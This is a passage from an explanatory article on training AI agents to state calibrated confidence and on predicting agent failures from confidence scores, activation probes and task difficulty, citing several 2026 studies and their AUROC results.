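4. The training algorithm makes a step more likely in future if its attempt did better than the average of the six, or if its confidence earned an above-average reward.

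Hathidara labels steps by the final result because many different actions can be reasonable at any one step. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward for stating c is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c equals p. If p is 0.2, for example, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.35.

Hathidara also trained the model on recorded attempts, using a similar reward. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on adventure games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the online shop. Six formulas for rewarding confidence, including the Brier score, gave similar results in the shop, while training without a confidence reward gave an AUROC of 0.56.

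When the agent instead learned from its own live attempts at household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Its success rate stayed at about 20 per cent. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from learning how rare success was. Average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent, closer to the 5.7 per cent of steps that belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated a confidence of 5.7 per cent would have had almost no calibration error.

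The ranking also improved, with the AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A model trained only to state its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Of the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56 and 66 per cent led to success, up from 49 per cent.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An AUROC calculated over all these steps can be high for reasons that have little to do with whether an attempt is going well. One reason is the step's position, because late steps belonged mostly to failed attempts. About 20 per cent of attempts succeeded, but they contained only 5.7 per cent of the steps, so successful attempts were on average about a quarter as long as failed ones.

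Suppose every success takes 10 steps and every failure takes 50. An agent that lowers its confidence by the same amount at each step, whatever happens, gets an AUROC of 0.9, because 80 per cent of the steps in failed attempts come after every successful attempt has ended. But its confidence at any given step is the same for all attempts, so it would not help a supervisor decide whether to intervene at step 5.

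This effect was large in Hathidara's tests on recorded attempts. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the three environments, higher than the trained agent's confidence in two of them. After Hathidara corrected statistically for both factors, the agent's confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. Before training, it scored close to chance after the same correction, so the training did add some information.

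Differences in difficulty between tasks also inflate the score, as they did for the truck forecaster who knew only the road network. In a large benchmark, almost every pair of a success and a failure comes from different tasks or different models. Such pairs made up more than 99.93 per cent of the total in the data that Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues examined in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). On one set of 80,000 attempts, a forecaster given only each model's failure rate on each task, and nothing about the current attempt, had an AUROC of 0.945.

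Hathidara separated these effects for the live household agent. Across different tasks, the AUROC of early confidence rose from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards. For successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant change. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. The main gain was that, after training, the agent's confidence differed between easy and hard tasks at its first step, before it had received any feedback.

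It may be easier for an agent to recognise a task it will fail than an attempt that is failing. Much of a task's difficulty is visible in its description and stays the same from one attempt to the next, so past results on similar tasks are informative. Attempts at the same task start out identical, and the mistake that separates them may come much later. Training also provides less information about attempts than about tasks. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step, including the first, so the agent learns about the task. It can learn how a failing attempt differs from a successful one only from a group with mixed results.

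An agent that notices a mistake may also fix it, which would leave mostly the failures it did not notice. This could help explain why Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found failing attempts harder to detect in stronger models. Among the 17 models they studied, their predictors had a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, and the researchers don't claim that ability caused the difference.

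In the adventure games, Hathidara's agent did learn, to some extent, to tell attempts at the same task apart. Its AUROC within the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step (interval 0.11 to 0.43). At that point, all attempts at a task shared the same opening text and differed only in the first action, so the agent may have learned to recognise a bad opening move. The gain shrank to 0.07 over the first three steps and vanished over whole attempts.

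In the live shop, the agent succeeded too rarely for a useful test. A version with 14 billion parameters improved slightly on household tasks. These results come from small models in simple simulated worlds, so it's uncertain whether the same training would help a leading model with a long programming job.

### Looking inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may contain information about its chances of success that its stated confidence leaves out. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict success from the activations.

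In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict, just before a model began its answer, whether it would succeed on mathematics and programming questions. Many of the probes had AUROCs above 0.7. By sending each question to a model that the probes predicted would succeed, they matched the accuracy of their best model on one mathematics benchmark while cutting the cost by up to 70 per cent.

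Some of this information was available without looking inside the model. For one small coding model, the probe's AUROC was 0.91, but a predictor that used only the words of the question reached 0.86. Longer reasoning also made success harder to predict in advance. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate in mathematics rose from 87 to 92 per cent, while the simplest probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe's AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, so most of the information was probably still there in a form that the simple probe couldn't use.

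Those tests used single answers. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, applied probes to 22,714 attempts by two open models at 1,231 programming tasks. The probes predicted whether the current version of the program passed its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. They also predicted the results of edits up to about 25 steps before the agent made them, though only somewhat better than chance at that distance.

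The figure of 0.83 doesn't establish that an agent's activations reveal whether its current attempt will succeed, because it combines different tasks and different stages of the work. A probe could do well by detecting that a task is easy, or that the agent has been working for a while, since the programs fail at least some of their tests at the start.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, using attempts from the same collection. Within the first ten turns, their probes had an average AUROC of only 0.51 for both models. The same activations predicted almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on. For one of the models, the test was precise enough to make an AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely. The two studies are compatible because an agent's activations can reflect the state of its current program without predicting how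 the attempt will end.

For agents built on Meta's Llama 3 models, predictions based on the agent's visible behavior improved as an attempt went on, with the AUROC within the same task rising from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20. For a newer model, Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC was still at chance after 20 turns.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated how good a monitor must be to make stopping attempts early worthwhile. They replayed recorded attempts under a fixed computing budget and counted how many tasks the agent solved. Stopping attempts after five turns increased the number solved only if the monitor's AUROC within the same task was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

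Choosing which tasks to attempt helped much more. On one budget, the agent completed 167 tasks when it started with those that another model had often solved and that cost the agent little to attempt, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. The ranking used each task's average cost in the recorded attempts, but a company facing new tasks would have to estimate that cost. The calculation also counts only the computing wasted by a failed attempt, so a less accurate warning might be worth acting on if a failure could delete a customer's data.
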